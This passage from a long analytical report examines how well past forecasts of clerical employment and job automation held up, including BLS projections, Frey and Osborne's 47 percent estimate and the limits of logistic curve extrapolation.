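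The household survey is the best single source for settling the disagreement. *Employed persons by major occupation, annual averages, 1987-2000* gives the survey's yearly counts under one set of definitions, which no longer count cashiers and counter clerks as clerical. Subtracting both groups from the survey's clerical figures for 1972 and 1982 makes those years roughly comparable.

| Year | Clerical workers (millions) | Share of all employment (%) |
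|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 13.0 | 15.8 |
| 1982 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| 1987 | 18.3 | 16.2 |
| 1990 | 18.8 | 15.8 |
| 1992 | 18.8 | 15.8 |
| 1995 | 18.4 | 14.7 |
| 2000 | 18.7 | 13.8 |

The clerical share of employment peaked in the 1980s, most likely in the first half. The exact year is uncertain because the gap between the 1982 and 1987 shares is small enough that remaining differences in definition could explain it. The share fell by less than half a point between 1987 and 1992, then by two points between 1992 and 2000. The number of clerical workers hardly changed between 1987 and 2000, while total employment grew by a fifth.

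Most of the conflicting dates can be explained. The study that dates the end of the rise to 1970 lists the major shifts over a century and a half, and fast growth did end around then. The figure of nearly one in five for 2002 comes from a survey that excludes the self-employed and most farm workers, which raises every other group's share. It therefore doesn't show that office work had kept its share of employment since 1980.

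The employer-based count is harder to reconcile with the household survey. In the employer survey, clerical jobs nearly kept pace with all jobs in 1980–90, but a major change in occupational definitions affects that comparison. The 1984–95 comparison doesn't have this problem, and clerical jobs still grew by 21 percent against 22 percent for all jobs. In the household survey, clerical work grew by only about 12 percent over the slightly longer period from 1982 to 1995, while total employment grew by 25 percent. The employer survey counts a person with two office jobs twice, while the household survey counts people once, by their main job, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Perhaps some office workers described themselves to the household survey as managers or administrators when their employers still listed them as clerks, which would fit the extraordinary growth of managers in the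 household figures. By 1995, the clerical share had just begun to slip according to the employer survey, but had already lost nearly two points according to the household survey.

### The score after ten years

By the employer count, the optimists were clearly right. Clerical jobs grew almost exactly as fast as all jobs, as Hunt and Hunt had predicted. BLS's more pessimistic projection for 1984–95 underestimated clerical growth by ten percentage points and total growth by seven, so it showed the clerical share of employment falling a little faster than it did. Leontief and Duchin's forecast of no growth was far off.

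The household survey is a stricter test because its data contain a clear turning point. The table below, which excludes cashiers, starts from the 1982 share of 16.5 percent and applies the change each forecaster expected by 1995. It also includes two naive benchmarks for comparison.

| Forecast for 1995 | Clerical share (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of 1972–82 continued | 17.4 | 2.7 |
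| No change | 16.5 | 1.8 |
| BLS, 1982–95 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Leontief and Duchin | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Actual | 14.7 | – |

BLS made the most accurate forecast. It got the direction right, beat both simple rules, and predicted that staffing ratios would start to fall when the available national figures still showed them rising. But it foresaw less than a third of the decline in the clerical share. Hunt and Hunt's "average to slightly below average" growth implies a share between the no-change figure and the BLS one. Their stronger claim, that growth could not be much below average, was wrong in this survey, where clerical work grew at about half the average rate. The trend in the overall share pointed the wrong way, as it did for Bishop and Carter, whose rule also missed the effect of the microcomputer.

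Leontief and Duchin also correctly predicted that the clerical share would fall, and they predicted a steeper fall than BLS did. But their error was larger than that of the trend forecast, which missed the turn altogether. They predicted that the share would fall by 29 percent in thirteen years, and it fell by 11 percent.

Roessner's forecast covers banking and insurance, so a national series can test only its general shape. The team expected the number of clerks to level off in the late 1980s and then fall by more than a third in the 1990s. Nationally, the number did level off at about that time, but it then stayed level throughout the 1990s. Banks and insurers would have had to be very unlike other employers for the forecast to be right.

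Drennan's extrapolation deserves more credit than it received. He expected the clerical proportion in his six industries to fall by about 0.6 percent a year, and the national share fell by about 0.5 percent a year between 1982 and 1990. The two figures measure different things and the match is partly luck, but he chose a good trend to extrapolate. Growing industries and cashiers kept the national share rising in the 1970s, while the proportion of clerks was already falling in the industries that had bought computers first. Forecasters could see where the rest of the economy was going only by looking at staffing ratios in those industries. Hunt and Hunt had found the same fall in finance but treated it as a local exception.

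### The score today

After 2000 the evidence no longer supports the optimists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lists office administration among the groups whose share of employment fell most between 2005 and 2015. Between 2014 and 2024 the share in office and administrative support fell by 2.1 percentage points, and BLS had not foreseen most of that decline.

The clerical share of employment has probably fallen by the 29 percent that Leontief and Duchin forecast, though this rough estimate combines two different surveys and could be off by several points. The share in the household survey fell by 16 percent between 1982 and 2000. Office and administrative jobs were 16.4 percent of all jobs in 2000 by BLS's count, so the 2.1-point loss between 2014 and 2024, from that level or a lower one, was a fall of at least 13 percent. Compounded, these two declines come to about 27 percent, and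 the real figure is higher because the share also fell between 2000 and 2014.

Secretaries are the clearest case. BLS projected that their number would grow 30 percent by 1995, and Hunt and Hunt wrote that it would "definitely increase". The 1980 census counted 4.1 million secretaries. In 2023 there were 1.8 million secretaries and administrative assistants, or 1.1 percent of the workforce, according to Rowland Manthorpe's essay *The case of the disappearing secretary*. The 2023 figure omits legal and medical secretaries, so the fall is somewhat smaller than it looks. BLS also expected the number of typists to grow to 1.1 million, but there were about 250,000 at the turn of the century and 45,000 recently. A 1986 National Academies report, quoted in Manthorpe's essay, concluded that secretaries' work was too varied and too social for machines to displace many of them.

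Even Roessner's most mocked assumption, that software would write software, has partly come true. The technology was far from ready in 1998, but Manthorpe reports that many engineers at Anthropic, an AI company, no longer write code themselves and instead manage AI systems that do.

### Why the fall came so late

Neither side in the 1980s had a good account of how office work would shrink. Leontief and Duchin pictured typists working five times as fast, so that an office needed fewer of them. Hunt and Hunt replied that cheaper typing would lead to more typing. In many offices, managers began to type for themselves. Manthorpe's mother, a secretary, came back from maternity leave in the early 1980s to find that the bosses had started doing their own letters, "seemingly overnight". The typing that machines did not take over moved, along with the filing and travel bookings, to people whom the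 statistics count as managers and professionals.

Habits like these spread unevenly, which helps to explain the long plateau. Early word processors still produced paper that someone had to copy, distribute and file, and much of that work disappeared only when documents moved onto shared networks. The boom of the 1990s also raised demand for administrative work of every kind, so for another decade some occupations grew while others shrank.

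The pessimists were also wrong about managers. Drennan predicted that growth in the number of managers would slow markedly because executives with computers on their desks would need fewer colleagues. Leontief and Duchin expected the number of managers to rise by 11 percent from 1982 to 1995, a third of the rate for all jobs. In the household survey, the share of employment held by executives, administrators and managers rose from 11.8 percent in 1987 to 14.6 percent in 2000, a gain larger than the clerical loss. BLS, which had projected strong growth for managers, was much closer.

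Hunt and Hunt limited their forecast to about ten years because they thought nobody could see further, and within that limit they did reasonably well. Roessner wanted a longer horizon so that schools and governments would have time to adjust, but the longer forecast gave dates that were much too early. An employer planning its offices in 1986 was better off with the ten-year forecast. But a girl of eighteen choosing a secretarial course that year would be thirty-two in 2000, with most of her working life still ahead of her, and almost all of the decline she needed to know about came after the period Hunt and Hunt covered.

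## What happened to the jobs that were forecast to be automated?

Leontief and Duchin estimated how much typing a word processor could save and converted that into a number of jobs. Others have made similar estimates for the whole economy, which added to fears in the 1960s and again in the 2010s that machines would soon do most work. Employment grew in the years after both scares. The best-known estimate of the 2010s gave some indication of which occupations would grow slowly, but it was almost useless for predicting how many jobs would disappear, or when.

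### Simon's forecast and the 1966 Commission

In 1960 the editors of a book asked Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Langlois (2002) reports in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon expected machines to be technically able to do any job in an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years". But he expected employers to give machines the work in which their advantage over people was greatest and leave the rest to people, even if the machines were better at both. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, Simon wrote, we should expect fewer bookkeepers per thousand employees and more stenographers.

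The technical forecast was wrong. No computer in 1985 could run a meeting or clean an office, and Hunt and Hunt still counted clerical workers as the largest occupational group in the country. The economic reasoning was more accurate. Langlois credits Simon with foreseeing that people would move towards design, management and personal service, where work is hardest to make predictable. Dictation machines replaced most of the stenographers in his example, though.

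People who cite Simon's forecast often drop its second half. *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, by the BLS researcher Michael Handel, lists it among AI's failed predictions as a claim that "machines will do any work" people can do, but Simon said only that they would be able to.

In August 1964, when unemployment was about 5 percent, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", as The New York Review of Books put it. By the time the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014). The commission's members, who included the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell, argued in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that technology affects which jobs exist, while total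 demand determines how many people have one. They wrote that if unemployment crept up in future, it would be "the fault of public policy".

The commission relied on BLS projections of the mix of jobs in 1975. BLS expected services, including transport and utilities, to rise from 59 percent of jobs in 1964 to 64 percent, and clerical workers to rise from 15.2 to 16.5 percent. The services projection was close, since Fuchs's count for 1978 is 60 percent without transport and utilities, which would add about five points. But at the height of the automation scare, BLS underestimated the growth of clerical work, which computers were supposed to eliminate. The clerical share had already reached 17.4 percent by 1972.

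The projections also assumed 3 percent unemployment, but the rate was 8.5 percent in 1975, a recession year. The commission would have blamed the government, and unemployment did fall in the later 1970s while automation continued. Handel points out that fears of a jobless future have tended to follow slumps: the Depression, the recessions before 1964, the weak recovery of the early 1990s and the aftermath of the 2008 crisis. Each of these episodes ended with a boom. Four cases don't prove that the next will end the same way, but they suggest that people easily mistake a recession for a lasting effect of technology.

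### How Frey and Osborne got to 47 percent

The automation scare of the 2010s centered on an estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. It came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. The most detailed account of their method is in *Behind the headline number* (2019), a critique by Coelli and Borland of the University of Melbourne.

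Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. They picked 70 that they felt sure about. They worked with machine-learning experts at an Oxford workshop to label each one, giving it a 1 if the best existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Thirty-seven got a 1, among them cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants. The other 33, including physicians, clergy, plumbers and waiters, got a 0.

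The next step was to find what set the two groups apart. Frey and Osborne thought that three kinds of work still held machines back: handling awkward objects, creative thinking and dealing with people. They chose nine O*NET ratings to represent these, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and fitted a formula that turns the nine ratings into a probability that the occupation belongs with the 37:

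probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

In the ordinary version of this formula, z is a weighted sum of the ratings. Frey and Osborne instead let z be a flexible curve, estimated with a Gaussian process, because it reproduced their labels better. They then applied the formula to all 702 occupations and counted every job in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk. Those jobs made up 47 percent of American jobs in 2010.

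The figure is therefore the percentage of workers whose occupations resemble, on nine ratings, the 37 that a workshop judged automatable. A score of 0.9 does not mean that 90 percent of the jobs will go, or that machines can do 90 percent of the tasks. The figure also depends heavily on the cut-off, which is arbitrary. Coelli and Borland recalculated it for other cut-offs, and for two simpler formulas fitted to the same labels. (Their count of jobs leaves out the self-employed, so they get 48 percent where Frey and Osborne got 47.)

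| Cut-off for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's scores (% of jobs) | Weighted sum (% of jobs) | Weighted sum with extra terms (% of jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2 | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| 0.7 | 48.2 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| 0.9 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 51.2 |
| 0.95 | 16.7 | 30.5 | 46.5 |

The estimates all depend on the 70 labels, and some of those are odd. The workshop's experts judged accountants fully automatable, although their O*NET tasks include interviewing workers and advising managers. Coelli and Borland gave this example in 2019, before language models could read and interpret documents, so it is weaker now. The experts were also told to assume that the data would be available. Collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs, so this assumption left some of the work out of their judgments.

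The scores also contradict the theory behind them. If jobs that need dexterity are harder to automate, occupations that need a lot of it should score low, but they tend to score high. Coelli and Borland trace this mainly to the labels, which showed no relation to dexterity. The theory may have been more accurate than the labels, since between 2013 and 2018 employment grew about six points less in occupations that need little dexterity than in those that need a moderate amount.

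### A statement about potential, read as a forecast

Frey and Osborne estimated what is now usually called automation exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work a technology could do. They wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and their calculation left out wages, regulation, the cost of machines and demand for the product.

They did not always keep to this. They suggested that the jobs were automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", and that one could read the probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Since most scores were close to 0 or 1, they described two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland reply that the formula pushes scores towards the ends, especially when the labels split almost evenly. An input (z) of 3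 gives a score of 0.95, and −3 gives 0.05, so a gap in the middle of the distribution gives no information about when jobs will be automated.

Most readers took the 47 percent as a forecast. *Oops* (2022), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster automation, described it as an estimate that technology would eliminate 47 percent of jobs over twenty years, and noted that the economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Even Handel's careful 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls it a "forecast of a 47-percent decline in the total number of jobs". Governments and consultancies applied the scores to other countries, often copying the American probabilities.

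The rise in total employment refutes the forecast that people took from the claim about technical potential, at least for the first ten years, but not the claim itself. A fairer test is whether occupations with high scores did worse than the others, as they should have if the scores measure anything relevant to jobs.

### Did high-scoring occupations do worse?

Occupations forecast to be automated grew somewhat more slowly than others. Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's automation risk scores with employment growth in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. High-risk occupations grew by 7.4 percent and the rest by 10.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The relationship is clearer across the full range of scores, where an occupation with a score of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a score of 0. But many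 occupations did not fit this pattern. For example, Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high risk, and their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

Georgieff and Milanez found a similar pattern in an OECD study of 21 countries, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in low-risk ones. Every country gained jobs overall, and countries where more jobs had been at risk in 2012 gained more. A country's average risk was therefore a poor guide to its overall employment, although risk helped predict which occupations within a country would grow more slowly.

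Three American tests can be roughly compared by how much of the variation in growth between occupations the scores explain. ITIF reports a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's score and job loss, so the scores explain about 7 percent of the variation.

| Test | Occupations | Period | Variation in growth explained by the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | 701 | 2013–18 | 2.4 |
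| ITIF | more than 600 | 2013–21 | about 7 |
| Atalay | broader groups | 2010–19 | 18.5 |

The gap between the first figure and the last is probably mostly due to the breadth of the categories. Atalay's are broad enough to put therapists, nurses and veterinarians together, and in groups that broad, many of the chance events that affect single occupations cancel out. Atalay also covered a longer period and measured growth in employment shares.

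In the same test, BLS projections made in 2010 explained 25.6 percent of the variation, more than the automation scores did. To see whether the scores contained information that BLS had missed, Atalay removed the part of the scores that the BLS projections could predict and compared the rest with BLS's errors. This explained another 8.3 percentage points, so the projections and scores together explained about a third of the variation. Handel also reports that BLS predicted changes in the size of Frey and Osborne's three risk groups over eight years better than the scores did. Handel worked for BLS and so had a stake in the comparison, but Atalay, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, did not.

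The scores may not add anything new, however. Economists had been sorting occupations by how routine their tasks are since 2003, and the scores have a 0.79 correlation with a measure of routineness. When Coelli and Borland controlled for broad categories of routine and non-routine work, the effect of the scores shrank by more than half and could have been zero. Routine office and sales occupations had grown by about 1 percent, and the other categories by 11 or 12 percent. On this evidence, Frey and Osborne had largely rediscovered the weakness of routine office work, which was already visible in the clerical share of employment.

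These percentages also don't measure whether the forecasts got the size of the changes right. Suppose a forecaster expects three occupations to shrink by 20, 40 and 60 percent, and they shrink by 1, 2 and 3 percent. The forecast explains 100 percent of the variation because the order and relative spacing are correct, but every figure in it is twenty times too large. So even a high percentage would support the scores only as a ranking.

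### Did the work itself become more automated?

Employment is an indirect test, since a job can become more automated without disappearing. *Predicting Job Automation* (Sampson, Brigham Young University, 2024) looks at automation directly, using an O*NET survey question that asks workers to rate how automated their job is from 1 to 5. It covers 397 occupations with answers in both the 2011 and 2023 databases.

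Frey and Osborne's scores explained 10.5 percent of the variation in how automated the occupations were in 2023. The naive benchmark, each occupation's own 2011 rating, explained 45.9 percent. The scores explained none of the change between 2011 and 2023. The 2011 ratings did predict the change, as low ratings tended to rise and high ones to fall.

Sampson suggests that the easy automation had already happened, or that AI was starting to reach skilled work. Part of the result is probably noise, because a typical rating comes from about thirty workers. An occupation rated too high by chance in 2011 would tend to get a lower rating the next time, regardless of any real change in its automation.

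A more serious problem with the survey is that the average rating fell over the twelve years, which is hard to believe. Sampson notes that people may stop thinking of a tool as automation once everyone has it, and that a job machines have taken over completely has no worker left to survey. The test shows that the scores did not predict what workers reported, but it is weak evidence about automation itself.

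### The occupations everyone named

Popular books on automation usually argue from examples, such as truck drivers, cashiers and translators. In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel collected 27 occupations that widely cited works had named as vulnerable to robots and AI, and followed them from 2008 to 2018.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 (thousands) | Change projected by BLS, 2008–18 (%) | Actual change (%) |
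|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 342 | −11.1 | −50.9 |
| Computer programmers | 427 | −2.9 | −41.3 |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 168 | 8.1 | −20.5 |
| Cashiers | 3,550 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,798 | 12.9 | 8.9 |
| Labourers and freight movers | 2,317 | −0.8 | 27.5 |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,227 | 13.7 | 29.7 |
| Interpreters and translators | 51 | 22.2 | 49.4 |
| All 27 occupations | 31,198 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
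| All occupations in the economy | 150,930 | 10.1 | 6.6 |

As a group, the 27 occupations grew slightly faster than the economy. The article presents BLS's accuracy for the whole group, 7.8 percent against 7.5, as reassuring, but the figures were close mostly because errors cancelled out. BLS's projections were far too high for the occupations that shrank and far too low for several that grew. BLS had also expected the group's share of employment to fall by half a point, but the share did not fall.

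Where jobs did disappear, AI was rarely the main reason. The article attributes the loss of telemarketing jobs mostly to "do not call" lists and caller ID, and the loss of programming jobs to offshoring. A forecast of decline may therefore be right for the wrong reason, which makes it a poor basis for the next forecast. Earlier computers had hardly affected ten of the occupations, so job losses there would have pointed to AI, but combined employment in those ten grew by 13.9 percent.

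Much older machines caused the steepest falls in American employment in those years. Between 1999 and 2018, the number of word processors and typists fell by 80 percent, data entry keyers by 66 percent and telephone operators by 90 percent. These were the jobs forecasters had worried about in the 1980s. Of 669 occupations tracked over the period, 81 lost more than 45 percent of their jobs. These occupations were generally small, so the 4.4 million jobs they lost were 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999.

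### From exposure to job loss

BLS analysts consider separately three things that an automation score combines: whether a technology can do the work, whether someone has turned it into a product, and how far employers have adopted it. According to Handel, they do not change a projection because of technical feasibility alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the same point about groundskeepers. Frey and Osborne's scores seemed to imply that their number would fall from a million to 50,000 within twenty years, but Brooks noted that no robots were doing that work in 2017. There were 1.2 million landscaping and groundskeeping workers in both 2008 and 2018.

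A small calculation shows how much the score leaves open. Take an occupation with 1,000 workers and a score of 0.9. Over ten years 40 percent of employers buy the machine, it saves them a quarter of the labour, and demand for the product grows by 12 percent:

1,000 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.25) × 1.12 = 1,008 workers

If every employer bought the machine and it saved 60 percent of the labour, the same calculation would give 448. The score is 0.9 in both cases because it does not measure adoption, labour savings or demand, which determine whether employment rises a little or falls by more than half.

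Jobs within one occupation also differ. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, whose work Coelli and Borland discuss, related Frey and Osborne's scores to the tasks individual workers reported doing and concluded that 9 percent of American jobs were at risk, not 47 percent. The 9 percent figure deserves less trust than it often gets as the sensible alternative to Frey and Osborne's, because the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. Coelli and Borland think the figure is lower mainly because the survey misses real differences between the occupations inside each group, so it is not good evidence that Frey and Osborne's experts were wrong by a factor of five.

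### Were the tests too early?

Frey and Osborne can reply that most of these tests ended before the forecast period did. Their period of "a decade or two" from 2013 ends between 2023 and 2033, but the employment figures in the tests stop between 2018 and 2021. They also said they were speculating about technology "in only the early stages of development". Similarly, the clerical forecasts of the 1980s looked far too gloomy after ten years but much less so after thirty.

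The reply is a good argument against anyone who claims that the danger has passed, but a weaker defense of the 47 percent estimate. High-risk occupations had 7 percent more workers in 2018 than in 2013, so to lose even half of their 2013 jobs by 2033, they would have to shrink by about 5 percent a year for fifteen years. Even slower declines have been unusual. Occupations that shrank by a quarter or more per decade between 1999 and 2018, which is about 3 percent a year, held only 9 percent of jobs in 1999. The risk ranking can also be tested before 2033, because the occupations at the top should begin to fall behind early.

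Results up to 2024 are mixed. Frey and Osborne's automation-risk scores were high for office, production and transport work and low for education and health care. Between 2014 and 2024, office and production work lost employment share, and healthcare practitioners gained it. Transport work gained share instead of losing it and grew far beyond the BLS projection, because online shopping increased demand for drivers and warehouse workers faster than machines could replace them.

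The remaining years of the forecast, to 2033, may not resemble those already tested. Software can now do much of the writing, coding and document work that experts in 2013 thought safe, and occupations rank differently on newer exposure scores made for generative AI. If office and professional jobs fall steeply before 2033, total job losses might come closer to what people feared in 2013, but some would be in occupations that Frey and Osborne scored as low risk, so the losses would not show that their ranking was right.

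Forecasts with a date are easier to judge. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning behind current AI, was very pessimistic about radiologists' prospects over the next five to ten years, and a paper in a leading radiology journal suggested that the specialty might soon cease to exist. Ten years later, radiology is still a specialty. The number of American radiologists treating patients rose slightly between 2016 and 2019, though their share of all physicians had been slipping since 2010. Hinton was wrong about the jobs but largely right about the technology, since software did learn to read many scans as well as specialists.

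A careers adviser comparing two occupations could reasonably use an automation score alongside the BLS projection, since the two together did better than either alone in Atalay's test. A government deciding how many training places to fund in 2030 needs to know how much employment will change and when, so it would have to look at adoption, savings and demand instead.

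## Would a different curve have caught the turning points?

Forecasters who lack good figures on adoption, savings and demand usually extrapolate the share itself, which requires choosing a curve. They usually choose a straight line, an exponential trend or a logistic curve, none of which can rise and then fall. A parabola can, and in 1980 it would have caught the turn in clerical work. But it would also have predicted a fall in the employment share of scientists and engineers, which instead grew by about 70 percent over the next twenty years.

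### Four curves through two points

In the census series that Hunt and Hunt converted to one set of definitions, clerical workers had 12.0 percent of American employment in 1950 and 19.6 percent in 1980. With s for the share in percent and t for the years since 1980, three simple curves pass exactly through both points:

straight line: s = 19.6 + 0.253 × t

exponential: s = 19.6 × exp(0.01635 × t)

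logistic with a ceiling of 100: s = 100 ÷ (1 + exp(1.411 − 0.01937 × t))

The line adds a quarter of a percentage point every year. The exponential grows by about 1.6 percent every year. The logistic grows almost like the exponential while the share is small, then slows as it nears the ceiling.

A damped trend starts like the line, but each rise is only a fraction φ of the one before. For h decades after 1980, the formula is

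damped trend: s = 19.6 + 2.53 × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where 2.53 is the average rise per decade since 1950. Two points cannot determine φ, so the forecaster has to choose it or estimate it from more data. The table uses 0.5, which gives a rise of 1.3 points in the 1980s, 0.6 in the 1990s and so on.

| Curve | 1990 (%) | 2000 (%) | 2020 (%) | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 22.1 | 24.7 | 29.7 | passes 100 in about 2300 |
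| Exponential | 23.1 | 27.2 | 37.7 | passes 100 in about 2080 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 34.6 | approaches 100 |
| Damped trend | 20.9 | 21.5 | 22.0 | levels off at 22.1 |

The actual share in 2020 was about 12 percent, a rough estimate from the household survey and BLS's later counts. This estimate leaves out cashiers, whom the census series includes. Cashiers held about 2.3 percent of jobs in 2018, so on the old definitions the share in 2020 was 14 or 15 percent. Alternatively, taking cashiers and counter clerks out of the 1950 and 1980 figures lowers the forecasts to 26 percent for the line, 31 for the exponential and 29 for the logistic. Either way, all three forecasts are about twice the actual share or more.

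Exponential curves do worst with small, fast-growing occupations. Computer operators rose from 0.16 percent of workers in 1970 to 0.40 percent in 1980. If their share had kept growing at that rate, one American worker in seven would have been a computer operator by 2020.

### Why a ceiling does not produce a fall

A logistic curve prevents such absurdities. With K for the ceiling and r for the early growth rate, its rise in a year is approximately

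r × s × (1 − s ÷ K)

The last term shrinks towards zero as the share nears the ceiling, so the curve cannot overshoot. But while the share is below the ceiling and r is positive, all three terms are positive, so the share keeps rising. A damped trend has the same limitation, because damping makes each rise smaller but never turns it into a fall.

A forecaster who chooses between an exponential and a logistic curve has already assumed that the share will not fall, and is deciding only how far it will rise. Forecasts of clerical work's share after 1980 were wrong because of that assumption.

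### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

A ceiling of 100 percent is safe but tells a forecaster little, since nobody expects every worker to become a clerk. The alternative is to estimate the ceiling from the data, which takes at least three points. If they are equally spaced in time and z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the inverses of the shares (1 ÷ s), then

K = (z₁ + z₃ − 2 × z₂) ÷ (z₁ × z₃ − z₂²)

Fitted to the clerical shares of 1950, 1960 and 1970, the curve has a ceiling of 92 percent and gives a forecast of 42 percent for 2020. Moving the data one census later, to 1960, 1970 and 1980, lowers the ceiling to 20.4 percent, which the curve has practically reached by 2020, and so cuts the forecast by about half.

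Small errors in the data matter almost as much. If the 1970 share had been 17.9 percent instead of 18.1, the ceiling fitted to the first three censuses would have been 45 percent. If it had been 18.3, no logistic would have fitted, because the share would have grown faster than exponentially. Hunt and Hunt describe their converted figures as far from perfect, so errors of 0.2 percentage points are quite possible.

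The reason is that when a share is 2 percent, the last term in the formula for the yearly rise is 0.90 for a ceiling of 20 percent and 0.98 for a ceiling of 100 percent. Recessions and survey errors make that small difference in growth hard to detect. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a study of S-shaped curves in several fields, found that they often fit past data well but predict poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth is fastest, to after it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when simulated observations stopped midway. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) points out that a few observations spread along the whole curve are more useful than many at one end.

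Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 logistic fits on simulated data to measure their errors. If the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the ceiling was less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. For a ceiling of 20 percent of employment, that means a range of 16 to 24 percent. These conditions were favourable, since the simulated data followed a logistic curve.

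The fits also tend to err on the low side. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. He compensates by trying several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years.

A recent dispute about AI involves the same problem. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the same data on 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, so on this one no model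 would ever have more than twice the horizon fitted for that day. The logistic matched the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so comparing the fits on the horizons themselves favoured the logistic.

Ge and colleagues wrote that "it is impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone", so they did not offer their curve as a firm forecast. They also proved that the product of several logistic curves, each starting as the last one slows, looks roughly exponential until the final one flattens. Growth then continues only if another technology arrives, which cannot be determined from the series. In October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* criticised METR's statistical method but still described its plot as an exponential increase, so the slowdown had not become visible in the plot.

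### Price and the growth of science

The historian of science Derek J. de Solla Price made the best-known forecast based on a ceiling in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. The number of scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries. Price argued that the number could not grow another hundredfold, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". He put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*. The arithmetic is right, since at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years.

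That argument shows that growth must eventually slow, but not when. Price believed that the slowdown had already begun, and speculated in a passage quoted by The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth* that growth was "about to stop upon the attainment of adult stature". In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) argued that growth in the leading countries had been behind the old trend since about 1950, and that the change from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling. That figure is correct for a logistic, which climbs from 26 to 74 percent of its ceiling in three of its early doubling times. Price concluded that the old pattern would virtually break down in those countries between 1980 and 1995, 30 to 45 years after 1950.

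Price's method could date saturation without a known ceiling, but it requires the date when the slowdown began, and a temporary slowdown looks the same as a final one. According to Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006), the number of American scientists and engineers grew by 73 percent in the 1960s and 39 percent in the 1970s, which seemed to support Price. It then grew by 60 percent in the 1980s and 43 percent in the 1990s. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports that by 2017 there were about 7.5 million of them, and their share of employment was nearly three times that of 1960. Growth became slower than the historical rate, with a doubling time of about 16 years between 1960 and 2000, but it did not come close to stopping.

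Much of the later growth came from work that hardly existed when Price was writing. Engineers and physical and life scientists together grew by about 950,000 between 1980 and 2000, while the other groups, which include computer specialists, grew by 1.7 million.

### A curve that can turn

In the 1970s the shares of clerical workers and scientists were both still rising, but much more slowly than before. The table shows forecasts from a logistic curve and a parabola fitted to each group's shares in 1960, 1970 and 1980. On a parabola, the gain in share changes by the same amount each decade. Clerical work gained 3.3 points in the 1960s and 1.5 in the 1970s, so the parabola gives a loss of 0.3 points in the 1980s and 2.1 in the 1990s.

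| Group | 1960 (%) | 1970 (%) | 1980 (%) | Logistic ceiling (%) | Parabola, 2000 (%) | Actual, 2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 14.8 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 17.1 | about 16 |
| Scientists and engineers | 1.35 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.32 | 3.70 |

The parabola did well at first for clerical work, putting the peak in the early 1980s and missing the 2000 share by about a point. It did worse later, predicting a share of 7.5 percent for 2020 and less than zero by 2030. It also predicted a steep fall in the share of scientists and engineers, which instead rose steeply. The logistic curve was too high for one group and too low for the other.

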